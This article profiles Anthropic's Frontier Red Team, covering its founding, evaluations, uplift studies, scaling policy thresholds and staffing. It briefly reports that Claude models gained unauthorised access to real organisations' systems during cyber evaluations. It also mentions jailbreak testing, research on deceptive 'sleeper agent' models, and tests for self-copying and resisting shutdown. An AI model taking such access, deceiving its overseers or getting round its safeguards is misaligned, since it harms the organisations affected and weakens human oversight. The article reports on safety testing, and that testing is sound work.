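# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: origin, mandate and staffing

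## What is Anthropic's Frontier Red Team?

The Frontier Red Team is the group inside Anthropic that tests the newest Claude models for abilities that matter to national security, chiefly in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy (how well a model carries out long tasks without human help). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, in 2021. Claude is its family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The industry calls the most capable current models "frontier" models.

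Members of the team try to get a model to do something dangerous under controlled conditions, measure how well it does, and report the result to the people who decide what protections a release needs. They are also required to publish their findings, which Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, described as unusual among AI companies. Goldman reported that the team had about 15 researchers in September 2025 and was led by Logan Graham, who had helped found it in 2022. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, still named him as its leader in July 2026.

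By then the team's work had expanded beyond testing. Anthropic now describes its mission as "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them". Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes one defensive project, in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude to rehearse cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant so that defenders could find weak points before attackers did.

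The team tests models because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same ability can be used for good or harm. A model that can help a vaccine researcher work out why an experiment with a virus failed can help a would-be weapon-maker do the same. The team made this case in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which first describes the company's hopes for Claude in biology and medicine and then discusses the misuse of those same abilities.

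### Red teaming, old and new

The term "red team" comes from security work. A company's red team acts as an attacker would, trying to break into the company's network or talk an employee into handing over a password, and then reports the weaknesses so they can be fixed. Anthropic does this too. In October 2024, it published plans to bring in outside specialists in penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), to simulate attacks by insiders and attacks through third-party software, and to build an in-house security team.

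Graham told Goldman that a security red team protects an organisation from outsiders by finding weaknesses in its systems, whereas the Frontier Red Team exists to protect society from Anthropic's own products. It does this by finding out what the models can do before those abilities become dangerous. Its members therefore ask what an AI could do if someone wanted to cause harm, and what AI will be able to do next year that it cannot do today.

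The change of purpose also changes what a red team finds. A security red team mostly finds faults that engineers can usually repair, while the Frontier Red Team more often finds skills the model has. Removing a skill in chemistry or programming may make the model less useful to honest users. The usual response to a worrying result is therefore to add safeguards outside the model, such as filters or limits on who gets access, and other teams do most of that work.

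Anthropic also uses "red teaming" for attacks on those filters. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model answers when it should refuse, and the company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it ran that year on its biological weapons filters. These attacks test how well the filters work, while capability testing measures what a user could get out of the model if the filters failed, so capability testers often switch them off. In the biology project behind Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), biosecurity experts used a private interface without the monitoring that covered the public version of Claude.

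### Evaluations

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test of what a model can do in one area. In its 2023 post, Anthropic explained how to turn expert knowledge into such a test. Experts first write down a threat model, which sets out which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to do harm, and how accurate it would have to be. They then spend a hundred hours or more with the AI model, learning how to get information out of it; in the biology project they spent more than 150. Engineers turn what the experts learned into tasks that a computer can run and score, so they can run the same test on the next model.

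In cybersecurity, the standard example is the capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the string or does not. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the team reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, solved about a third of the challenges in Cybench, a public set, within five attempts. Anthropic's best model a year earlier had solved about five percent.

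Allowing five attempts is fair if a real attacker could also try again, but it gives a higher figure than allowing only one. Public challenges and their solutions may also have been in a model's training text, so the team wrote new challenges to check that the improvement in Claude's hacking was real.

Anthropic's researchers have warned against trusting safety scores too readily. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes a company post from November 2026: "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The researchers warned that details as small as whether the questions are multiple-choice can change the results.

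### Uplift

A model can score high on a test of dangerous knowledge without making anyone more dangerous, if people can find the same information with a web search. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. In July 2023, Anthropic was already calling for repeated comparisons between language models and search engines.

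In an invented example, twenty people with no training in biology each have a day to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory task, and experts mark the plans out of 100. Ten people have only the internet, and their plans average 30 points. The other ten have the internet and the model, and their plans average 45. The uplift is 45 − 30 = 15 points or, as a ratio, 45 / 30 = 1.5. If the experts judge that a plan needs at least 80 points to work in a real laboratory, and the best plan in the model group scored 62, then the model raised the average score by half, but none of the plans written with it would work.

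In early 2025, the Frontier Red Team reported results from a small controlled study in which novices with Claude did better on a written exercise about acquiring a biological weapon than participants without a model. Even the best plan from someone with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The team concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. It still considered the question open, because the models were improving fast and one study's result provides little evidence of how soon a later model will supply the missing steps.

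Measured uplift also depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. If the group has last year's chatbots, each new model may show only a little uplift even while the whole field grows more dangerous. Anthropic avoids this in one part of its current safety policy by suggesting a comparison between a model's help to weapon developers and a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

### Thresholds and the Responsible Scaling Policy

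That policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first issued in September 2023 and which calls for stronger protections as models' capabilities become more dangerous. The RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it. By July 2026 it had reached version 3.4. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a tier of required protections. Anthropic at first applied the term to models as well, but since October 2024 it has used it only for the protections, so "an ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model that runs under ASL-3 protections.

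Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with the existing ASL-2 protections if tests showed that it was still far enough from the thresholds. If the model had crossed a threshold, the company had to have the ASL-3 protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that in the first version of the policy Anthropic had also promised to pause development and release if it could not get adequate protections ready in time.

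The Frontier Red Team's tests provide evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Goldman, the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, the first model with that status. Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and added filters against questions whose answers might help someone build a weapon. It called the step "precautionary and provisional".

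Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company sets four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a kind that already exists, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- A model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded group would otherwise need in order to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.
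- People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.
- Models could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

None of the four is about hacking itself, although much of what the team publishes is about cybersecurity. Anthropic now uses the ASLs only as names for protections it already maintains. For more advanced abilities, it has stopped listing exact controls in advance, which it found too rigid, and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

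### Teams that are easy to confuse with it

Several other groups at Anthropic do work that sounds similar.

- The Safeguards team writes usage rules, builds filters and acts against misuse of models that are already in public hands.
- Threat intelligence, a function within Safeguards, investigates the real people and groups who misuse Claude; the cases in its September 2026 report, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists.
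- The Alignment teams study whether the models themselves behave as their makers intend, and one of them, Alignment Stress-Testing, looks for ways in which Anthropic's methods for securing that behaviour could fail.
- The ordinary security staff protect Anthropic's own network, offices and model weights from intruders.

The Frontier Red Team's remit has loose boundaries, and some of its work is close to threat intelligence. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) covers the team's study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The team sorted the attackers' methods by a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and found that about two thirds of the attackers had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware.

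Two Anthropic posts about the same events show the division between the red team and Alignment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published under the Frontier Red Team's label, describes what happened when Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and what the company would change. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later under the Alignment label, also covers a fourth incident and examines the models' own conduct.

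### Timeline

- 2022: Graham helps to found the team.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic reports its biology project and announces that it is building up a research team for frontier threats red teaming.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic issues the first version of the RSP.
- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.
- August 2025: The team launches a public blog, Red.
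- 11 March 2026: Anthropic forms the Anthropic Institute under its co-founder Jack Clark and makes the team part of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.
- November 2026: Anthropic lists 38 posts by the team, one of them announcing an opt-in service that looks for security holes in open-source software.

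## How did the team begin?

The Frontier Red Team started as one man's proposal in 2022 and became a staffed research team in the second half of 2023. Accounts of its origin give either year, depending on whether they date it from the proposal or the staffing.

### 2022 or 2023?

Logan Graham was a special adviser to the British prime minister for two years, until July 2022. In a CV published by the US Congress, he dates his job as head of the Frontier Red Team from November 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that he had pitched the idea of the team to Anthropic, joined part-time in 2022 and then got a full-time job building it. His CV doesn't distinguish part-time from full-time work, so it is unclear when he went full-time.

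Anthropic's own statements from 2023 describe a team that barely existed, so Graham probably applied his latest title to his whole time in the job, as people often do. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic announced that it was "building up" a research team for frontier threats red teaming, its name at the time for expert-led testing in national-security subjects, and invited applications. An advert with the same date appeared on a job board run by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that lists openings at companies it backs. Menlo Ventures' *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2023) opens with "We're building a team that will hunt and mitigate extreme risks from future models" and lists biosecurity, cybersecurity and deception as subjects. This suggests the team had its present name when hiring began, but the advert was still online in July 2024 and Anthropic could have edited the title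 by then.

Anthropic was still calling the team new in late 2023, when it described its safety work to the British government. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* lists six research teams, none of them the red team: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. It gives frontier threats red teaming as an example of work led from outside the six, by a member of technical staff (a general title for Anthropic's researchers and engineers) who was a former UK government official and was "launching a new research team". The official is not named, but the description fits Graham, whose CV gives a start date about a year earlier.

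Graham arrived in 2022 to do the job that became the team's work, but 2023 is the better founding date for the team as a unit of the company, because that is when Anthropic announced it publicly and hired people around him. Goldman wrote that Graham "helped found" the team in 2022, which means he may have had co-founders, but she did not name any.

### Why Anthropic needed specialists

Anthropic had practised red teaming before Graham joined. It had paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to provoke its models into bad answers, and it released the resulting data for free. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, another of its statements to the British government, the company said one such dataset had been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

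Crowdworkers can recognise an insult or a slur, but few can judge whether advice on growing a virus would work. Without that judgement, a tester cannot tell a dangerous model from one that only sounds knowledgeable. Anthropic concluded that it needed people with decades of experience in the subject. It also had to be able to trust them with secrets, because the model's answers might be dangerous.

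Anthropic called its biology work "a test project." It wanted a baseline of how risky current models were and a procedure it could repeat in other subjects.

### The biology project

The work took about six months, up to July 2023. Anthropic described its partners at the time only as "top biosecurity experts". In November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified them as staff of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm. The fullest account came a month later, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), prepared for a forum convened by Senator Chuck Schumer. Casagrande wrote that Anthropic initiated the contact and that Gryphon had been working with developers of language models since February, three months after the start date on Graham's CV.

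When the partners wrote their threat models, they had to decide how often the AI model would need to be right to be dangerous. A single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger, because making a weapon requires getting many steps right in sequence.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a task has eight steps, and a user who cannot tell good advice from bad needs correct advice on all of them. If the model is right 70 percent of the time on each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that all the advice is correct is 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent. At 95 percent per step, it is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. A moderate gain in accuracy on single questions can therefore greatly improve the user's chance of getting through the whole task, at least on paper. A trained scientist who can spot the errors can use a much less accurate model, so the same score can mean different levels of risk for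 different users.

Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, then wrote several dozen questions covering the whole technical path to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to releasing it. They aimed the questions at gaps in knowledge that would stop an attacker. They questioned Claude through the unmonitored interface and spent part of their 150 hours learning to jailbreak the model.

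Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a made-up one the next. Casagrande and his colleagues therefore asked every question at least ten times to measure how often the answers were correct.

With the developers' help, Gryphon also tested versions of the models that simulated what had existed several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the study had happened at an unusual moment, because a year earlier he would probably have called the risk low, and a year later models that could "truly aid misuse" might already have been on the market.

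### What it found

Anthropic reported that the best models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied, but not in all. Larger models seemed more capable than smaller ones, and the company expected access to tools to make models more capable still. It thought a model without safeguards could speed up a would-be attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could let the attacker do some tasks that they couldn't do before. It said both effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly fast.

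Casagrande's account is more alarming. He wrote that the models gave useful and accurate information at every stage of the path and answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. A colleague who had done postdoctoral work on a virus capable of causing a pandemic found that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can be right on every topic occasionally and still be unreliable on most of them. Casagrande's statement drew on work for several developers, and he did not attribute each result to Claude.

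The project's weak point was the comparison between models and the internet. Anthropic claimed that a model could help an attacker more than the internet alone, but in the same post it left the comparison with search engines to future work. Casagrande acknowledged the gap, writing that the red-team study by itself could not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable anyone, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well.

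The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to fill the gap in an experiment with Gryphon. Teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. In Casagrande's preliminary account, the teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better but the scientific side no better. He suggested that either the models made too many errors to support a long scientific plan or the participants did not yet know how to use them well. The operational advantage may not have held up. In its 2025 post on biological risk, Anthropic cited a 2023 experiment of similar design, apparently this one, that found no statistically significant difference between the plans.

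Other biosecurity specialists doubted that a lack of information was the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that each stage of a bioweapons project needs different, highly trained people. Much of their knowledge is tacit, learned by working with fragile material and hard to write down. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that nobody can reliably predict how a new pathogen will behave once it spreads. Anthropic's question-and-answer project could not test either objection because it measured only what Claude knew. That knowledge is necessary for the danger Anthropic described, but far from sufficient.

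### The two-to-three-year warning

Anthropic nevertheless warned that the risks could become real in two to three years, "rather than five or more", if developers did nothing to reduce them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the same forecast to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee a day earlier. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said that AI systems at the time could fill in some of the harder steps of making a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He called the prediction that later systems would fill in all of them a "straightforward extrapolation".

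Amodei based the forecast on growth in the inputs to training. He said the number of chips used was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Multiplied together, those figures give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. They measure only inputs, and Amodei gave no formula for converting them into skill at biology. Gryphon's finding that models from a year earlier had done worse on the same questions was better support for the forecast, though it covers only a short period.

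The timing of the warning has held up fairly well. In March 2025 Anthropic placed its models below the level of substantially higher risk, but by May, 22 months after the post, it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. In September 2026, WDBO reported, Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that its newest models would help sophisticated users do so. The stronger prediction, that models would supply every missing piece, remains unproven. The five cases covered in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* concerned research that could have aided a weapons programme, not a finished weapon.

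### Fixes and secrets

During the project, Anthropic also found that simple changes in training reduced the model's harmful answers by making it better at telling harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. The changes drew on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles.

The company also tried classifiers, separate models that screen Claude's inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. It aimed them at the chain of steps an attacker must complete. Because an attacker needs many expert-level answers that fit together, a filter can help even if it misses a few. By July 2023, Anthropic had put these measures into the public version of Claude, and Amodei told the Senate that it had also built systems to identify and stop users who broke its rules in this area. The company gave no figures for how well the measures worked or how many biologists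 with legitimate questions they hindered.

Gryphon then took on a second job for Anthropic, holding workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to decide which kinds of misuse Claude should learn to refuse. According to Casagrande, their list went well beyond weapons against people and included help with destroying an ecosystem, disrupting laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and reconstructing passages that editors had removed from sensitive papers.

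Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive" and kept them out of the post. The post also omitted the questions, the scores, Gryphon's name and the version of Claude that the experts had tested. When Semafor asked for more details in November, the company declined. Amodei offered private briefings to any senator who wanted one. He also said that Anthropic had briefed officials and private research institutes, and that all of them had found the results "disquieting".

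Anthropic had good reason for the secrecy, since a list of the questions that Claude answered well would have helped people who wanted to misuse it. But the secrecy also meant that the public had to take the warning on trust from a company that was asking for new rules at the same time. Casagrande's statement explained much of the method, but it is not an independent check because Anthropic had hired his firm to do the work.

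### Washington in July 2023

The post came out at the end of six days in which AI companies and the US government had settled a good deal about testing. On Friday 21 July, seven companies, Anthropic among them, agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The first item in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was red teaming by both company staff and outsiders. The companies promised to give significant attention to several dangers:

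- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- what models can do with tools, including control of physical systems
- the ability of a model to copy itself
- bias and discrimination

Except for its last item, the list is close to the Frontier Red Team's later remit. In its statement on red teaming for the British government, Anthropic said it had supported including the practice in the commitments. Its biology project was already months old when it gave that support, so the company had already begun most of the work it was promising to do.

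The commitments were also narrow. They covered only models more powerful than any already released, and the White House named Claude 2, which Anthropic had launched that month, among those already released. They did not require the biology project or any further testing of Claude 2, and they set no penalty for breaking them. In practice, they gave Anthropic a reason to have a standing team, since each more powerful model it released from then on would need the same kind of examination.

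Amodei testified the following Tuesday and asked for more than the companies had promised. He wanted laws that made such tests compulsory and kept a model off the market until it passed, prioritizing national-security risks. The tests should also take place at regular points during training, he said, so that developers could catch a dangerous ability before they had gone too far. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. He proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, as the overseer.

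The biology study was his main evidence. The next day, Anthropic published its post about the study, which included the call for recruits, so the work was put to political use before the team was staffed. Anthropic did not hide this. In the post, it described national security as a field in which governments and AI companies could easily cooperate, because governments already knew the subject.

### What Anthropic asked for

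Anthropic made two main requests in the post. The first was for new organisations to test models for national-security risks, acting as intermediaries between AI companies and governments. They would have to be impartial and able to keep secrets. A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, and a government agency may lack access to the model or people who know how to use it. Anthropic did not say who would set up these organisations or pay for them.

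By late 2023, Anthropic had told the British government that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested its models for the ability to gather resources, copy themselves and resist being shut down. It had also contracted a third party, which it did not name, to look for misuse relevant to national security. This was probably Gryphon, which worked for Anthropic as a contractor, so the arrangement would still have fallen short of the one described in the post. Government institutes in the United States and Britain later took on part of the role, testing Anthropic's models before release under voluntary agreements.

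The second request was for a way to report dangerous abilities found in AI models, and Anthropic had begun a pilot with other laboratories. It wanted something similar to the practice in software security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the software's maker first, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. The case for sharing is stronger than with most software flaws because large models are trained on much the same text, so if one can provide certain information about viruses, its rivals probably can too. Amodei expected many of the useful fixes to be easy for other companies to copy.

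Neither proposal would affect developers who did not want to take part. Anthropic warned in the post that bad actors might take a capable model with freely available weights and train it further on biology, with no filter to stop them. Amodei told senators that bad actors might also steal a model or build their own. In response, Anthropic set out to learn early what the next models would be able to do, and it gave that job to the new team.

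## Who leads and staffs the team?

Logan Graham has led the Frontier Red Team since it began. The team had 11 people in December 2024 and about 15 a year later, and it also relied on dozens of outside contractors. Most of the members known by name have doctorates in science or engineering.

### Logan Graham

Graham earned a degree in economics at the University of British Columbia, then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and finished a doctorate in machine learning in 2020. His thesis was about causality and interpretability, roughly, how a program can learn what causes what and how people can understand its decisions. According to Graham's CV, he also worked from April 2019 at X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, where he led the computer modelling for a project that applied machine learning to biology.

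In July 2020 he became the British prime minister's lead adviser on AI, technology security and data policy. He writes in his CV that he conceived and wrote the country's National AI Strategy and oversaw its strategies on biosecurity and on AI in defence. Government strategies usually have many authors, so the CV is better evidence of his subjects than of his share of the work. He lists no earlier job in cybersecurity, the subject of much of the team's later work.

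At Anthropic, he has also co-written research with other teams. One paper, on "sleeper agents", was about models deliberately trained to deceive that kept deceiving after safety training. Another was about classifiers that defend Claude against jailbreaks.

Graham still held the post on 23 July 2026, when Revell reported his call for industry-wide safety standards. The team's web page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, listed no staff names in November 2026.

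### The people who work for him

In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal named the leads for the team's three main subjects: Newton Cheng for cybersecurity, Anjali Gopal for biology and Daniel Freeman for autonomy. Gopal has a doctorate in bioengineering. Cheng and Freeman trained as physicists, and Goldman counted three physicists on the team in September 2025.

Choosing a physicist to run hacking tests fits Anthropic's hiring habits. Contrary Research quotes Amodei as saying in November 2024 that the company had concentrated on hiring senior people from top companies and "theoretical physicists who learn fast". Amodei was a physicist before he moved into AI.

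Robert Heaton, a London-based member of the team, wrote in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (2025) that in February of that year autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity each had a small sub-team. Each sub-team first worked out what would make a model dangerous in its subject and which abilities the model would need. It then designed tests for those abilities, ran them on a large scale and tried to predict when models would gain the ones they lacked. The sub-teams also built safe demonstrations to show to experts and officials.

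Other engineers work across all the subjects, building and running the evaluations that the RSP calls for. They make the sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) where a model can attempt something dangerous without doing harm, and the software that gets the best possible performance out of the model. Heaton called the role "the best job in the world" for generalist engineers interested in AI.

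Keane Lucas became one of the team's public representatives in August 2025, when he spoke at DEF CON, the world's largest hacker convention, about Claude's results in hacking contests. He is a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic listed both Lucas and Cheng as possible mentors in an advert for fellowships starting in May and July 2026, so both were probably still at the company early that year.

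The same fellowship list included Nicholas Carlini, a well-known hacker who used Claude to find serious flaws in Linux. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves* profiled him in June 2026 as an Anthropic researcher. His work overlaps with the team's, but neither the profile nor the list shows that he belongs to it.

The leadership of the cyber work may have changed in 2026. In the middle of that year, Anthropic advertised for a *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* to hire and run a new cybersecurity team inside the Frontier Red Team. The lead would be responsible for the company's "overall defensive cybersecurity vision" and all its public-interest research on cybersecurity. That is a larger job than the one the Journal described in 2024, and Anthropic did not say in the advert whether Cheng would report to the new lead, move elsewhere or apply for the post.

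### How large is it?

Anthropic has grown much faster than the team. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that the company grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, the year it began recruiting for the team. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025) gives a lower figure of fewer than 200 for late 2023. Pasricha's figure fits better with Amodei's account, in which the staff rose from about 300 to 950 in less than a year before November 2024.

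The team's 11 people in December 2024 were therefore about 1.2 percent of the company's 950. By December 2025, Kahn put the total staff at about 2,300, and Graham's CV from the same month gives 15 researchers, or about 0.65 percent. The company had grown to about 2.4 times its earlier size, while the team had grown by about a third. If the team had grown as fast as the company, it would have had about 27 people.

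The share could fall without Anthropic testing its models less, because many of the new employees were in sales, marketing and customer support, and the team's engineers had automated much of the testing. Anthropic's 2025 job advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* described past projects that ran thousands of evaluations at once and cut the time for an evaluation from days to minutes. But people still had to decide what a new danger would look like and whether a strange result mattered, and the number of people available for that work had barely changed.

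In its job adverts of early 2026, Anthropic still called the team "small" and "focused" but did not say how many people were on it. The team is also a small part of the company's safety staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reported in 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of employees worked on safety.

### Contractors

Graham says on his CV that he built and directed a team of "15 researchers and dozens of external contractors". "Dozens" literally means at least 24, so the contractors would outnumber the researchers. He may have been counting every contractor the team had used since 2022, many of whom probably worked for only a few weeks.

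The contractors supply knowledge that the staff lack. The 2023 biology project depended on virologists and microbiologists from Gryphon Scientific, and an outside firm later built some of the team's cyber tests. In the RSP evaluations advert, Anthropic told applicants that they didn't need expertise in any area of risk, because they would be building tools to help experts write new tests quickly.

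A team of 15 could hardly cover virology, hacking and robotics without contractors. The drawback is that people outside Anthropic can't easily assess how skilled the evaluators are. If a contractor marks Claude's answers on growing a virus, for example, the score depends on that person's skill.

### What the team hires for

When Anthropic first advertised for the team, in July 2023, it wanted "an unusual combination of backgrounds". Its examples included a benevolent hacker curious about language models, a chemist who builds AI agents to help with research, and someone who has written scenarios of serious AI risk detailed enough to test. It told readers not to rule themselves out if they fitted none of these descriptions, because the right candidates probably wouldn't match them.

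Graham told Goldman two years later that he wanted "craftiness" more than any other skill, field or background. The 2025 evaluations advert similarly lists a "hacker mindset", strong Python programming and a determination to find gaps, and does not require previous AI research. Dan Lahav, whose company had tested Claude 4, told Goldman that the team needs "hardcore AI scientists" who can also explain their results clearly.

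By 2026 Anthropic wanted more specialised people. Its advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* listed deep expertise in cybersecurity first, and favoured applicants who had written exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or done well in hacking competitions. *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* sought people to build "model organisms" of dangerous autonomous systems, which are examples made deliberately so they can be studied safely, and AI agents to defend against such systems. Experience with robots was a plus. Another advert from that year was for a hardware lead.

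The red team advertised for a biosecurity scientist in January 2025, in Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* (2025), which the company took down that August. In July, Anthropic had advertised a similar post in its Safeguards team, in *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* (2025). The red team may simply have filled its vacancy. But its web page in November 2026 listed cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems as its subjects, but not biology, so the company may well have moved some of the biology work to Safeguards.

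The team also became less willing to let new hires work outside San Francisco. Heaton wrote in 2025 that most of his colleagues were on the US West Coast, with some on the East Coast and a couple in London. The team was then recruiting in both the US and the UK. People hired for its 2026 cyber and autonomy posts had to move to San Francisco before they started.

### Clearances and pay

Although the team is concerned with national security, none of its adverts for cyber, autonomy or evaluation posts requires a security clearance. In the 2026 cyber and autonomy adverts, the team asks only that applicants be comfortable with "sensitive projects that require discretion and integrity". Anthropic also offers to sponsor visas, which opens the jobs to foreigners who could not normally get an American clearance.

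Other parts of the company are stricter about security clearances. Anthropic wanted its National Security Policy Lead to hold a TS/SCI clearance, one of the highest in the US government, or to have held one within the past two years. It counted a Top Secret clearance as an advantage for an engineering post in threat intelligence. Staff without clearances can't see classified information, so the team needs government partners for tests that depend on it, as some nuclear tests do.

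The salaries are high, and they exclude shares in the company, which Anthropic described in 2023 as a major part of the package.

| Date of advert | Post | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Research scientist, cyber | $320,000–600,000 |
| January 2025 | Research scientist, biosecurity | $280,000–340,000 |
| 2025 | Research engineer, RSP evaluations | $280,000–425,000 |
| 2026 | Research engineer or scientist, cyber | $320,000–850,000 |
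| 2026 | Research engineer, autonomy | $320,000–850,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Lead, cyber | $485,000–690,000 |

The top salary for a cyber researcher rose by 42 percent between 2023 and 2026. It exceeds the top salary for the cyber team's leader, perhaps because a single advert for researchers covered everyone from junior engineers to senior scientists who would set the research strategy. Biologists were offered much less, probably because fewer technology companies compete to hire them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was recruiting enforcement analysts in 2026 to stop weapons-related misuse, with salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s. These analysts needed expertise in fields such as biology or explosives but did not write code.

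### Does the team select for believers?

Graham told Goldman that he was "AGI-pilled", by which he meant that he believed AI models would just keep getting better. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) He said the team held diverse views, but that the people who chose to join it were probably more AGI-pilled than most. The mid-2026 advert for the cyber lead made hiring "AGI-pilled cybersecurity researchers" part of the job.

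People who expect fast progress may see it too readily. This matters little when a computer does the scoring, as in a capture-the-flag challenge, but it matters more when the team chooses which abilities to test or interprets a mixed result. In its small biology study of early 2025, for example, the plans were better but still unworkable. Someone who expects rapid improvement would take those plans as an early warning, while a sceptic might take them as reassurance. The team left the question open partly because it expected fast progress.

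Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who oversaw the Frontier Red Team, told Goldman that the company's forecast of "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027" came from the kind of tests the team was running. Anthropic had included that forecast in its submissions to the White House.

Anthropic has a good case for hiring believers anyway. Finding a hidden ability takes persistence, and a tester who expects a model to fail may give up after a few attempts and report that the ability isn't there. In safety testing, that mistake can be worse than a false alarm. Belief also hasn't stopped the team from reporting Claude's weaknesses. In his DEF CON talk, Lucas described how Claude, when overwhelmed, started musing about the philosophy of security or invented flags. Carlini's change of mind also suggests that evidence can persuade doubters. He was known as the industry's "professional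 skeptic" of claims about AI and hacking until he used the new models himself.

Still, Graham chose the staff whose diverse views he vouches for, and hiring for belief tends to exclude the people most likely to object when colleagues read too much into a result. The staff's shares in Anthropic may create the opposite bias, since a finding that delays a release could cost them money. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, because optimism about AI progress mainly affects forecasts, while a financial interest matters most when a release is at stake. Heaton wrote that the sub-teams predict when new abilities will emerge. If the team published those predictions with dates, outsiders could easily check whether it had been expecting too much too soon.

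## Where does the team sit inside Anthropic?

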